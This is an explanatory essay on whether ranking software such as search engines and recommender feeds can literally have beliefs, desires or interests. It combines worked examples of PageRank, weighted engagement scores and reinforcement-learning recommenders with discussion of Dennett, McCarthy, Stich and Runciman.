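# Whether search engines and recommender algorithms have beliefs or desires

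## The question, and how ranking software works

Search engines and recommender systems are programs that select a few items to show a user, from a collection far too large for anyone to look through, and put them in order. A search engine does this in response to a typed query, while a recommender, such as the video feed on a phone, does it without one. In this report, "ranking software" means any program that orders or filters items for a user, which includes both.

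People talk about ranking software much as they talk about each other. Someone looking for a hotel in France might say, "Google thinks I meant Paris, Texas," and someone up later than planned might say, "The feed wants me to keep watching." Specialists talk this way too. In *The Future of Search*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2025) explains that engineers train a language model by having it produce "what it thinks will be the next word". In a longer draft of the essay, MacKenzie recalls a 2011 article about Google titled "It knows" and finds the title still perfect.

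All of this may be shorthand, as when people say that a storm is trying to reach the coast without meaning that it has plans. The question is whether talk about ranking software is always shorthand or sometimes literally true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, supports the literal reading. The political theorist David Runciman, however, holds that a search engine does not care what anyone searches for. "Google" also names both a company and a program, so the sentence about Paris might be true of one and false of the other.

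### Belief, desire, interest and caring

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, and it is mistaken when it does not. A desire moves its holder to make the world match it, and if the world does not match, the desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* cites Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 work and several later writers for this distinction.

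Anscombe's own example was a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If "butter" is on both lists but the man has bought margarine, the detective can correct his record by changing the word, but the shopper cannot correct his mistake by crossing out "butter" on his list.

By these definitions, "Google thinks I meant Paris, Texas" is literally true only if the search engine has a state about what the man meant that is supposed to be accurate, and is mistaken because he meant Paris, France. "The feed wants me to keep watching" is literally true only if some state of the feed moves it to bring about more watching. Causing more watching is not enough, since rain, which has no desires, can do that too.

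Both definitions allow stricter and looser readings, and much of the dispute depends on which one to adopt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists hold that a state counts as a belief only if a norm of truth governs it, so that nobody keeps a belief they take to be false. On that reading, a number in a database that no evidence ever alters is not a belief, even if it happens to be right. Beliefs and desires also work in pairs. In the encyclopedia's example, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party. Together these facts support the prediction that he will stay away, but neither would alone.

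An interest is something that can go well or badly for a being, whether or not the being wants it. A small child has an interest in being vaccinated even if she screams to avoid it. The feed has an interest in watching time only if it is better off when people watch, and that does not follow from what its engineers built it to increase. Caring is closer to desire but requires more. A person can want a lift to arrive without caring about lifts, whereas someone who cares about a thing has a lasting desire that it should go well, and how it turns out matters to her.

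None of these definitions mentions consciousness, by which philosophers mean there being something it is like to be in a state. People keep their beliefs while they sleep. The encyclopedia gives the examples of speakers who follow the grammar of their language without being able to explain it, and of a person who wants for months to propose marriage but spends most of that time thinking about other things. Some psychologists go further and allow mental states that never become conscious at all, such as the intermediate steps of vision. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, holding that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious. If he was right, a search engine with no capacity for experience has no beliefs. If he was wrong, a program that feels nothing might still have beliefs. Interests and caring are harder to separate from experience, since many people doubt that anything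 can go well or badly for a thing that could never feel. But that claim needs an argument, so it is better not to build it into the definition of "interests".

### How a search engine orders pages

Whether a search engine has states of the right kind depends on what is inside it. Long before anyone types a query, programs called crawlers fetch a web page, collect its links, fetch the linked pages, and repeat the process. Google's crawlers had taken in more than a billion pages by June 2000, MacKenzie reports, and the company still tries to cover virtually every site except those that bar crawlers or ask to be left out.

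The engine builds an index from the text of these pages. Like the index of a book, it lists the pages where each word occurs. When someone searches for "paris hotels", the engine looks up both words and keeps the pages that appear on both lists. It can answer in a fraction of a second because it does not have to read the web at that moment.

Search engines that relied on matching words were easy to fool. In the 1990s, owners of porn sites filled their pages with popular search terms in the same colour as the background, so that crawlers read them but people did not see them. A search for "beach holidays" could return a screen of porn. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, then doctoral students at Stanford, addressed this problem by using the links between pages. A link is a little like a citation in a scientific paper, and a citation from an authoritative source counts for more. Their algorithm, PageRank,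 gives every page a score made up of contributions from the pages that link to it. Each of those pages divides its own score equally among the pages it links to. This definition is circular, as Page admitted, but a computer can find the scores by repeating the calculation.

Suppose the whole web consists of three pages about Paris, Texas. The city's page links to the museum's page and the hotel's page. The museum's page links to the hotel's, and the hotel's page links to the city's. Every page starts with a third of the total score, and in each round it passes its score along its links.

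| Round | City | Museum | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| Settled | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

The settled scores reproduce themselves: the city receives the hotel's whole 0.4, the museum receives half of the city's 0.4, and the hotel receives the other half plus the museum's 0.2. The city has only one incoming link and still ties with the hotel, which has two, because its single link comes from a high-scoring page that links nowhere else. The usual form of the calculation also gives each page a small fixed amount, so that a closed circle of pages cannot soak up the entire score. For a web of N pages,

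score of a page = 0.15/N + 0.85 × (sum of the shares it receives).

With that change the three scores settle at about 0.388, 0.215 and 0.397.

PageRank measures links and contains no information about the man who wanted the Louvre. Anything that could be called a guess about his meaning enters later, when a model combines many signals (matching words, link score, language, the searcher's location) into one score for each page. Engineers train this model rather than writing it by hand. They collect past searches along with evidence of which page served the searcher, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numbers until the pages with better evidence get higher scores. Some of the evidence comes from clicks. As MacKenzie points out, a user who opens a link and comes straight back to the results has probably not found what they were looking for. Search companies also pay people to grade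 results for sample queries, and can use the grades to train the model or check a proposed change.

People in Dallas who search for "paris hotels" might often open a page about France, return within seconds, then open a page about Texas and stay there. A model trained on enough of these visits will score the Texas page higher for that query from Dallas. A visitor to Dallas who is planning a trip to France will then see the Texas page first, and if he says Google thinks he means Texas, he is describing that ranking.

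A language model is a network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, and it can write whole answers one word at a time. By late 2025 a Google user might have to scroll past an "AI Overview", a summary written by such a model, before reaching any links, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT let people skip the list of links altogether. MacKenzie considers chatbots potentially a more serious threat to Google than the competition lawsuits against it. Crawling, indexing and ranking are still needed, because commonly a search runs first and the language model composes its answer from the passages found. The answer can be false, for example if it says that a museum opens at nine when it opens at ten, whereas a list of links asserts nothing and its order can be unhelpful but hardly false.

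### How a recommender fills a feed

A recommender has no query to match, so it uses the user's past behaviour instead. Large services usually split the job in two, as Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues explain in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026). A fast retrieval stage cuts the catalogue down to a set of candidates, and a slower ranking model orders them.

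Retrieval commonly works with vectors, which are lists of numbers. One network turns a user's history into a vector, another turns each item into a vector of the same length, and the program multiplies the two position by position and adds up the products. With vectors of two numbers (real ones are much longer), a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a cooking video at (0.8, 0.2) give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The same user and a football video at (0.1, 0.9) give 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the program selects the cooking video. Training adjusts the numbers until users land close to the items they responded to. Nobody decides that the first position stands for cooking, and the positions seldom have a meaning anyone could name. Since the program can calculate the vectors in advance, it only has to look for nearby vectors when the user opens the app.

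The ranking model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways. A formula gives each type of response a weight and combines the estimates into one score. For example, an imaginary service with two videos to rank might give a like the weight 1, watching to the end the weight 2, and a report to the moderators the weight −50.

| Response | Weight | Video A: probability | Video A: contribution | Video B: probability | Video B: contribution |
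|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Finish | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Report | −50 | 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.001 | −0.05 |
| **Score** | | | **0.40** | | **0.60** |

Video B goes first, although the user is more likely to like video A and more likely to finish it. The risk of a report outweighs both. If the service's engineers cut the report penalty from 50 to 10, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.64, and the order flips while every probability stays as it was. (The switch comes at a penalty of about 28.)

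Direction of fit offers one way to compare the two kinds of number in this table. The probabilities are estimates, and they can be wrong. If forty in every thousand similar viewers report video A, then 0.01 is too low. No fact about viewers could make the weight −50 wrong in that way, because it is somebody's choice about what the system will promote. The estimates therefore resemble beliefs and the weights resemble desires, and a large part of the dispute is about whether this is more than a resemblance.

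The formula is realistic. The social network X released the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes the central model as an adaptation of Grok-1, the language model of X's sister company xAI. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, the notes that accompany the code, the model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and a weighted combination of these predictions gives the post's final score. The May 2026 edition of the notes adds new sources of posts, including advertisements, and keeps the weighted score. Real weights can be very unequal. In one reading of an earlier release, Twitter in 2023 valued a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the author at 75. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports this reading but cautions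 against taking it at face value.

### Prediction, trial and long-run reward

The woman who says that the feed wants her to keep watching is attributing an aim to it, so it matters what engineers trained the feed to increase. A system's objective is the quantity it is trained or programmed to maximize, and recommenders have quite different objectives.

The plainest method is to predict the next response. Engineers take logs of what users did and train a model to give a high probability to what actually came next. YouTube uses a system of this type for retrieval. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe how they took a ready-made language model, gave every video a short code derived from its content and from which videos people watch together, and trained the model to write out the code of the video that a user clicked next. The quantity to be reduced in training is, in essence,

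−r × log P(clicked video, given the user's context and history),

where r is a handcrafted reward for the click. If the model had given the clicked video a probability of 0.2, the logarithmic part of the penalty is 1.61; at 0.5 it would have been 0.69. Training therefore pushes the probability up, and a click with a high reward pushes harder than one with a low reward. (In practice the engineers save money by sampling clicks according to their reward and then counting the sampled ones equally.)

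Netflix reports something similar. In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) turn a member's viewing history into ordinary text, feed it to a language model, and read off a score for every title in the catalogue. In a large live test, their system did significantly better than the ranking model Netflix was then using. Their stated goal is long-term member utility, a stand-in for satisfaction and retention. The model trains on past plays and ratings, with extra weight on those the engineers regard as signs of long-term value. The engineers' concern for the long term is built into their choice of weights, and a model of this type could perform perfectly in training without calculating what happens after the next play.

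A bandit algorithm learns from the results of its own choices. The name comes from the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown odds, who must give up pulls on the machine that looks best so far to learn about the others. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers use the method on billions of short videos to choose the still image that represents each one on the home page. For each candidate image, the program counts successes (the viewer opened the video or kept watching) and failures (the viewer skipped or ignored it). These counts define a spread of plausible success rates, which narrows as evidence accumulates. Each time the video comes up, the program draws one rate at random from each image's spread, shows the image with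 the highest draw, and adds the outcome to the counts.

Suppose one image has had 4 successes in 10 showings and another has had none in 2. If the program started with no preference, it now estimates their success rates at about 0.42 and 0.25. The weaker image will still win the draw about 23 times in 100, because two failures are weak evidence. As evidence accumulates, the losing image appears less and less. In the live test, this procedure raised what Google calls satisfied engagement by 3.23 per cent over a fixed image from the middle of the video, whereas showing the candidates at random lowered it by 0.97 per cent. The system only chooses pictures for videos that another model has already ranked, and it does not distinguish between viewers.

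Reinforcement learning extends the objective over a series of recommendations. For example, a loud video might have a 50% chance of being finished, after which every viewer closes the app. A quieter video might have only a 40% chance, but every viewer stays for two more videos, each with the same 40% chance of being finished. A system that scores only the next response ranks the loud video first, by 0.5 to 0.4. A system that adds up the whole series, weighting each step at 0.9 times the one before, ranks the quiet video first because it scores 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324, or about 1.08.

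YouTube's REINFORCE recommender is the best-known historical case. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, kept a vector for each user's current state and updated it after every event. It is "our belief on the user state", they write, which makes the belief the engineers' own. From this vector and a vector for each video the program calculated a policy, that is, a probability of recommending each of millions of videos. A video that the user did not click earned nothing; other activity earned a reward, and the engineers added up the rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours. Training then changed the policy in proportion to

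R × (the change that makes the chosen video more likely),

where R is that sum. A recommendation with a good evening after it became more probable the next time.

Most of their effort went into correcting a bias in the logs, which came from older versions of the recommender. A video that those versions had shown often had more chances to earn rewards. In a simulation with ten items, where item 10 was the best and the old system mostly showed the worst, training without a correction gave items 5 and 6 about 14 per cent of the recommendations each and item 10 less than 5 per cent. They corrected for this by multiplying each example by the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the old system's, which makes rarely shown items count for more. The simulated policy then settled on item 10. On YouTube, the same correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the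 most-nominated videos, without a significant change in viewing time. A further correction, which accounted for users seeing a page of videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent and slightly lowered the number of videos watched. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding such effects together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next.

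The system that Chen and colleagues describe was one of many that proposed candidates for YouTube's feed, and a separate model ranked the proposals before anyone saw them, so their work does not show that the feed as a whole was a single agent. Systems described as using reinforcement learning also differ in what they optimise. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec, the recommender of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, uses reinforcement learning in production mainly to align its output with another model's scores, not to optimise reward over the long run. Their own system does optimise total reward over a listening session, counting one point for a like and up to a tenth of a point depending on how much of the track was played, but they have tested it only on recorded data.

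YouTube's ranking model is a stronger current example. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, report that it estimates the long-term value of showing a given order of videos to a given user. Engineers define that value with a reward based on the user's behaviour during a session, and revising the reward is now partly automatic. Agents built on Google's Gemini language model search the logs for patterns (for example, that videos people share also get more watch time), rewrite the code that defines the reward, and submit the best versions for live trials, which YouTube judges by its most important business measures. Several of the resulting changes have gone into service. There are therefore at least two candidates for what the feed might want: to increase the reward that the ranking model is currently trained on, or to improve the measures the company uses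 to decide whether to keep that reward. These goals can diverge. Wang and colleagues note that a model may get better at increasing a badly chosen reward while its users become less satisfied.

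## The case for yes: treating the system as a rational agent

A feed that wanted a higher reward would often pick the same videos as one that wanted better business results. Before deciding which of the two a feed wants, we need a reason to say it wants anything. The best-known reason comes from how people play chess against computers.

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. In the design stance, a person who knows the program follows its instructions by hand, assuming that every part does the job its designer gave it. People often take this stance towards simpler things, as when they expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. In the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics to trace the electrical energy through the circuits. This would be far too much work for a game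 of chess, but it is the natural stance when something breaks, because the program can't explain, for example, why an unplugged computer doesn't respond.

Even the designers of the best chess programs of 1971 could no longer predict the programs' moves from their design. But an opponent can still ask which move would be best, given the program's goals and its information about the position, and expect the program to make that move. Dennett named this the intentional stance. The prediction fails if the program has a weakness that an outsider couldn't guess, and often several moves look equally good. Still, the method narrows the many legal moves to a few worth considering.

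Dennett wrote that it is a small step from there to calling the machine's information its beliefs and its goals its desires. The machine has to be able to use this information, unlike a sheikh who owns the Encyclopaedia Britannica but reads no English. But Dennett did not claim that the machine really believes anything. His definition covers whatever people can predict by ascribing beliefs, and he was happy for readers to call those beliefs "Intentional whatnots" instead. A machine's opponent, redesigner and repairman can take different stances towards it without contradicting each other. On this cautious version, "The feed wants me to keep watching" may be a good guide to what the feed will do next, whether or not it is literally true.

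### From useful to true

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) dropped this caution. In *True Believers*, he argued that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict using the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word, with no further condition to meet.

Dennett placed this claim between two pictures of belief, both of which he admitted were cruder than anything a serious theorist held. In one, a belief is like a virus: a person either has it or doesn't, and a good enough examination would find it. In the other, believing something is like having style, and the answer depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett held that whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is an objective fact, but that we can see it only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by checking how well the resulting predictions turn out. Interpretationism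 is the general view that a thing has beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts and explains its behaviour well.

The method is to treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. We then expect it to pursue what it wants in light of what it believes.

As a first approximation, we can assume the system believes every truth that matters to it and that its experience has put within reach. Dennett could have counted the spectacle-wearers and trouser-wearers in the rooms he sat in, but he did not know the ratio because it did not interest him. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next bar stool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The list of desires begins with survival, food, comfort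 and the like, and grows to include whatever the system believes will help it get them. A search engine has no such appetites, so its first desires have to come from its purpose.

Dennett argued that even an observer who could predict human behavior from physics alone would miss something by ignoring beliefs and desires. He imagined Martians who can predict human beings particle by particle. If they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, they can calculate in advance how his fingers will move on the telephone dial and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But unless they see that a different broker with a different voice could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed what Dennett called a real pattern in the world.

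Seeing the pattern also makes prediction much easier. Dennett imagined a bystander who hears a woman on the telephone say that the caller is coming home early with the boss, and ask for a bottle of wine. The bystander predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but he has to calculate every junction and near miss along the way, and the bystander's success looks like magic to him. Taking the intentional stance is optional, but whether it would work is a matter of fact, and Dennett held that having beliefs depends on that fact.

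Ranking software has patterns of this sort. When a video service replaces its ranking model, every number inside may change, but a user who finishes cooking videos still gets more of them. An engineer who knew both sets of numbers but didn't notice this would have missed something true about the feed. The pattern also doesn't have to match anything inside the model. Dennett was certain that people's behaviour has the pattern, but thought it only probable that the brain contains separate parts corresponding to separate beliefs. If he was right to distinguish these claims, we don't need to examine a ranking model's internals to find out whether it has beliefs.

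### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, came to a similar view through engineering. He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it.

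Ascribing beliefs to a machine can be legitimate but nearly useless, as with a thermostat. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. When it believes the room is too cold, it sends a message to the furnace. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy admitted that people understand thermostats perfectly well without this ascription, and that the example was partly a provocation, which John Searle, for one, rejected. The ascription is still slightly useful because thermostats measure temperature by various mechanisms and the same three beliefs fit them all.

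Treating a system as a rational agent is more useful when something goes wrong. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither had made a mistake. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but could not because a valve was stuck. Similarly, when a computer with many users refused to run one man's program, it might believe that he had used up his quota or had just had his turn, and a technician could test each guess while knowing little about the code. A shop owner who cannot find her own shop on a search engine can reason in much the same way. Perhaps the engine thinks that the shop has closed or is in another town, and each guess gives her something to check.

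McCarthy thought that people would have reasons to talk about a program's beliefs even if they had the complete program: they may be unable to observe its current state, simulating it may be far too slow, and no finite number of simulations can establish a general statement about what it does. The last reason applies even to a company that can run its ranking model on any user's history in a fraction of a second and see exactly what that user will get. Each run gives the result for only one history, while "It thinks that people who skip two news clips dislike news" describes what the model does across many users, including those who have not signed up yet.

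Beliefs can't be ascribed arbitrarily, so McCarthy gave criteria for judging the whole set of beliefs together. The set should include the obvious consequences of the beliefs in it, be as consistent as possible, and change for reasons, such as a new observation. Together with the goals ascribed to the machine, it should explain what the machine does. If the machine makes assertions, the set should include them unless there is reason to think the machine is lying. If several sets meet these criteria equally well, the smallest is best. A stone therefore has no beliefs, because it does nothing that beliefs would help explain.

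### A misspelled query and two videos

Suppose a man types "pairs hotels" and the search engine shows him hotels in Paris. We can predict this from the intentional stance by treating the engine as a rational agent whose purpose is to give people the pages they are looking for. Given its record of millions of queries, it ought to believe that people sometimes mistype "Paris" as "pairs" and that hardly anyone is looking for a hotel called Pairs. It ought therefore to believe that this man means Paris, and since it wants to give him what he is looking for, it will show him hotels there. The same ascriptions let us predict that it will correct "pairs weather" and leave "two pairs of socks" unchanged.

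An engineer would describe the correction as a calculation. A simple spelling corrector multiplies how often people search for a phrase by the chance that someone who means that phrase will type what this man typed. With imaginary figures:

| What the man might mean | Searches per million | Chance of typing "pairs hotels" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| paris hotels | 900 | 0.005 | 4.5 |
| pairs hotels | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

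If the program corrects a query whenever an alternative scores at least three times as high as the original, it will correct this one, because the alternative scores about 4.5 times as high.

The calculation allows predictions that describing the engine's beliefs does not. If a chain called Pairs Hotels opened, someone taking the intentional stance would expect the engine to learn of it eventually. The engineer could predict that the engine would stop correcting the query once people searched for the chain twice in every million searches, when the ratio would drop to about 2.3. The calculation also explains what talk of beliefs takes for granted. Dennett compared explanations in terms of beliefs to loans, because they assume intelligence that must later be explained by showing how parts that understand nothing do the job. The table gives that explanation for the claim that the engine understood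 the man.

The engine is wrong about a man who really was looking for a hotel for couples. Dennett expected false beliefs to rest on true ones, and this one rests on true beliefs about what most people mean.

In the earlier example of a feed with two videos to rank, we can ascribe to the feed the belief that this user is more likely to enjoy video A than video B, but also more likely to report it. We can also ascribe a desire for likes and finished videos, and a much stronger desire to avoid reports. An agent with these beliefs and desires would put B first, as the feed does. It would switch to A if A's maker cut out whatever was offending people. The engineer predicts the same switch, and can say that A will overtake B once its chance of being reported falls below 0.6 per cent, if the other numbers stay the same.

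In the ranking stage, describing the system as a rational agent differs little from describing its mechanism, because the ranking formula already separates estimates from weights, much as the agent description separates beliefs from desires. The two descriptions differ more in the retrieval stage, where engineers can't tell what a user is about to see by reading the numbers in a vector. They must either run the program or, as the user does, ask what a sensible agent with access to the user's history would choose.

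### How much the argument lets in

Dennett himself raised the objection that the intentional stance could make anything a believer. His example was the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The stance then predicts that the lectern will stay put, and it does. Dennett answered that the stance gives no predictive power in this case that people did not already have. Everyone knew that the lectern would not move, and he had made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

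This seems to exclude a 1990s search engine that only matched words. Anyone who thought it wanted to help a woman who typed "beach holidays" would have expected pages about beaches, but she might have got porn. Saying instead that the engine only wanted to list pages containing her words, and believed that these pages contained them, gives the right prediction but only restates the design, much as the lectern's beliefs only restate the fact that it stays where it is. By contrast, a user who knows nothing about how a large recommender works can predict that finishing three videos about bread will bring more baking videos, and that skipping those will make them stop appearing. No easier description would have let her predict this.

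The thermostat also fails this test, at least for an engineer, yet Dennett counted it as a believer. He did so with some embarrassment, calling it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. Later, in Philosophy Now, he put quotation marks around what it "wants" and around its "belief" about the temperature. But he could not exclude it on the ground that engineers have a better method, because he also found it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. If people can have beliefs even though the Martians can predict them using physics, a thermostat can't be ruled out just because an engineer can predict it from a wiring diagram.

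So the thermostat and the lectern must differ in what they do. The thermostat responds differently to a hot room and a cold one, and one short description covers both responses, while the lectern does the same thing whatever happens. By that standard the word-matching engine belongs with the thermostat, since its results depend on what people type and what the pages contain. Dennett saw no "magic moment" on the way up from thermostats to people, and his argument puts all ranking software on a scale rather than dividing it into programs that believe things and programs that do not. Saying that a program at the bottom of the scale has beliefs therefore claims little. If the old engine had beliefs only in the sense that a thermostat does, they fell far short of what people mean when they say that Google thinks they want Paris, Texas.

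A system moves up the scale as its connections with the world become more numerous and varied. Dennett argued that a simple thermostat's state hardly counts as a belief about heat, because someone could fit the same mechanism to a water tank or a train and it would control the level or the speed just as well. A more elaborate thermostat might have an eye that can pick out shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do without rebuilding, and strengthens the case that its states are about heat and about the particular room it heats.

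The same test separates recommenders from one another. Suppose that one has data only on which users watched which items. If someone replaced every cooking video with a knitting video that had exactly the same viewing record, nothing inside the program would change. So "it believes that this is a cooking video" is too strong, and "it believes that people who finished those will finish this" is about right. The YouTube retrieval model that He and colleagues describe uses codes derived partly from the content of each video, so the replacement would change the codes. There is a better case that this model has beliefs about cooking. A modern search engine uses text, links, clicks and locations, so it would be even harder to exchange the two Parises without changing anything inside it.

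### What exactly it believes and wants

Even when a system is well connected, people can disagree about how to word its beliefs. We could predict the same list, with the Texas page first, by saying that the search engine believes the man means Paris, Texas, or by saying that it believes people in Dallas who type these words tend to stay on the Texas page and has no beliefs about what this man means.

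Dennett accepted that two interpretations might predict a system equally well, and better than any others, and that there would then be no further fact about which is correct. He thought this mattered little in practice for human beings, because they do so many different things that a rival interpretation almost always fails somewhere. McCarthy compared it to breaking a code, where a short message might have two solutions but a long one almost never does. Ranking software is often like the short message, because it produces little besides an order of items, and many interpretations fit the same order.

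People also make their beliefs more specific by putting them into words, sometimes more specific than their behaviour requires. Dennett imagined a customer who asks for some baked beans and gets the reply, "Yes sir. How many?" A search engine that returns only a list of links never has to be that specific. But if it also writes that the museum opens at nine, McCarthy's conditions favour ascribing to it the belief that the museum opens at nine, and not merely a belief about which pages people click.

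The YouTube feed's desires are easier to identify, provided one first specifies the system. Suppose that the current reward counts shares, and that chasing shares has begun to make viewers less satisfied. Someone who thinks the ranking model wants a higher reward will correctly predict more videos of the kind people share, while someone who thinks it wants better business results will get this week's videos wrong. Over several months, however, the Gemini agents and the staff who run the live trials are likely to replace the reward, and the desire for business results will then correctly predict what the model, agents and staff do as a whole. By Dennett's standard, both desires can be real because they belong to different systems.

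### Agents that make mistakes

All of this depends on treating the system as rational, and people are often not rational. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in the early 1980s, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) argued that Dennett's notion of belief could not replace the ordinary one. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little change, people suppose that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. But an ideally rational agent cannot be bad at sums, so a person who had only Dennett's notion of belief could not give the most natural explanation of the boy's mistake.

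Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. The first, which Stich called the hard line, is that where rationality fails, talk of beliefs fails too, and people have to fall back on the design stance. Dennett described people's treatment of the insane in roughly this way, but the hard line does not help with the lemonade stand, where everyone still talks about the boy's beliefs without difficulty. The soft line starts with an ideal agent and subtracts the defects that experience reveals, such as a poor memory or weak arithmetic.

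Dennett had misgivings about building mistakes into the theory. He wrote that if a group of bad chess players made an average of three illegal moves per game without noticing, nobody would say they were playing a version of chess that permits three illegal moves. By 1981 he sounded more relaxed about this. In a passage that Stich quotes, he says that people of course learn about each other's frailties from experience, but they add this knowledge to a framework that assumes rationality. In *True Believers*, Dennett held that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

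The soft line suits ranking software well. Suppose a woman buys a refrigerator from an online shop, and the shop recommends refrigerators to her for the next month. The shop's recommender has a record of the purchase and, by assumption, wants to sell her things, so it ought to believe that she doesn't need another one. On the hard line, the ascription of beliefs and desires fails, and we can say only that training linked looking at refrigerators with buying them. On the soft line, the recommender is an agent that is bad at distinguishing one-time purchases from weekly ones. The soft line's description is more useful because it predicts the same mistake with mattresses but not with coffee.

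Stich preferred the soft line to the hard one, but he thought the notion of an ideal agent should be dropped altogether. In his view, people attribute beliefs by comparing others with themselves. To say that someone believes it is raining is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would make the speaker say "It is raining", and the similarity depends partly on what she would infer from it. This explains why people readily attribute beliefs to someone who makes familiar mistakes but doubt that someone who makes bizarre ones has beliefs at all. A recommender that advertises a second refrigerator to a customer who has just bought one makes a mistake few shop assistants would make, and a system that fails in such unfamiliar ways will not resemble its users closely enough to count as having beliefs. Stich also required beliefs to be inner states that help to cause behaviour, so on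 his account successful prediction alone cannot show that a system has them.

Philosophers also dispute why anyone should expect rationality. For living things, Dennett relied on natural selection, which he thought would favour animals with mostly true beliefs. Stich replied that it favours useful beliefs. An animal that falls ill once and avoids everything resembling what it ate will have many false beliefs about food, and may live longer for it. With ranking software, training takes the place of evolution, and in one respect it supports Dennett's view better, since engineers often train a model specifically to make its estimates match what users did. But this training guarantees accuracy only about what is in the logs. Before Chen and colleagues corrected for the biased logs in their simulated recommender, anyone who expected it to recommend the best item would have been wrong.

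Stich's most damaging argument uses a concession by Dennett. In a reply to Stich, Dennett allowed that some discoveries would upset the belief that people are genuine believers, such as finding that some of them were organic puppets controlled remotely from Mars. Stich pointed out that on Dennett's view this should not matter, because the puppets would be exactly as predictable as before. If it does matter, being a believer takes more than predictable behaviour and depends partly on where the control comes from. Engineers can change a feed's weights overnight, which raises the same doubt about whether it has beliefs, however well its users predict it.

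## The case that nothing matters to a search engine

A user can predict a search engine well by treating it as an agent and still doubt that anything matters to it. David Runciman supposedly put this doubt bluntly, saying that a search engine does not care what anyone searches for.

Runciman defends a broader view in his books. In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) separates machines that think from machines that act. His example of acting without thinking is a thermostat, which turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing or why. He also expects intelligent machines to lack a conscience, a heart and a soul, probably for ever. In an excerpt from his 2018 book *How Democracy Ends*, printed in The Economist's *The death of democracy and birth of an unknown beast*, he writes that the modern world is already full of powerful "unthinking machines", including states and companies.

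None of this shows that a search engine wants nothing. A newborn baby sucks without knowing what she is doing or why, but she still wants milk. People without a conscience often want a great deal. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, a review of *The Handover*, uses murderous sociopaths to make the related point that intelligence can exist without moral values. We therefore have to decide what the remark about search engines means before we can tell whether it is true.

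### Four things the remark could mean

The claim that nothing matters to a search engine could mean that it has no feelings about queries, which few people would dispute. It isn't pleased by an unusual question or bored by the millionth request for tomorrow's weather.

It could also mean that the engine has no preference among queries. This is nearly true of the ranking model, which orders pages for whatever query arrives. The program that suggests how to finish a half-typed query is a harder case, because it ranks the queries themselves. If it puts "paris hotels" above "paris hostels" because more people type the first, it is only predicting. If engineers gave extra weight to queries that attract advertisers, the program would favour those queries just as the feed described earlier disfavours videos people report.

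Having no preference among queries does not imply the much wider claim that a search engine has no preference about anything, including whether its results are good. An impartial librarian does not mind whether a reader asks about tax law or tarot, but she cares very much that he leaves with the right book, and she goes after him if she has sent him to the wrong shelf. Her impartiality is part of doing the job well, since a librarian with favourite subjects would serve some readers worse. A search engine might likewise be indifferent to what people ask and still aim to give them good results.

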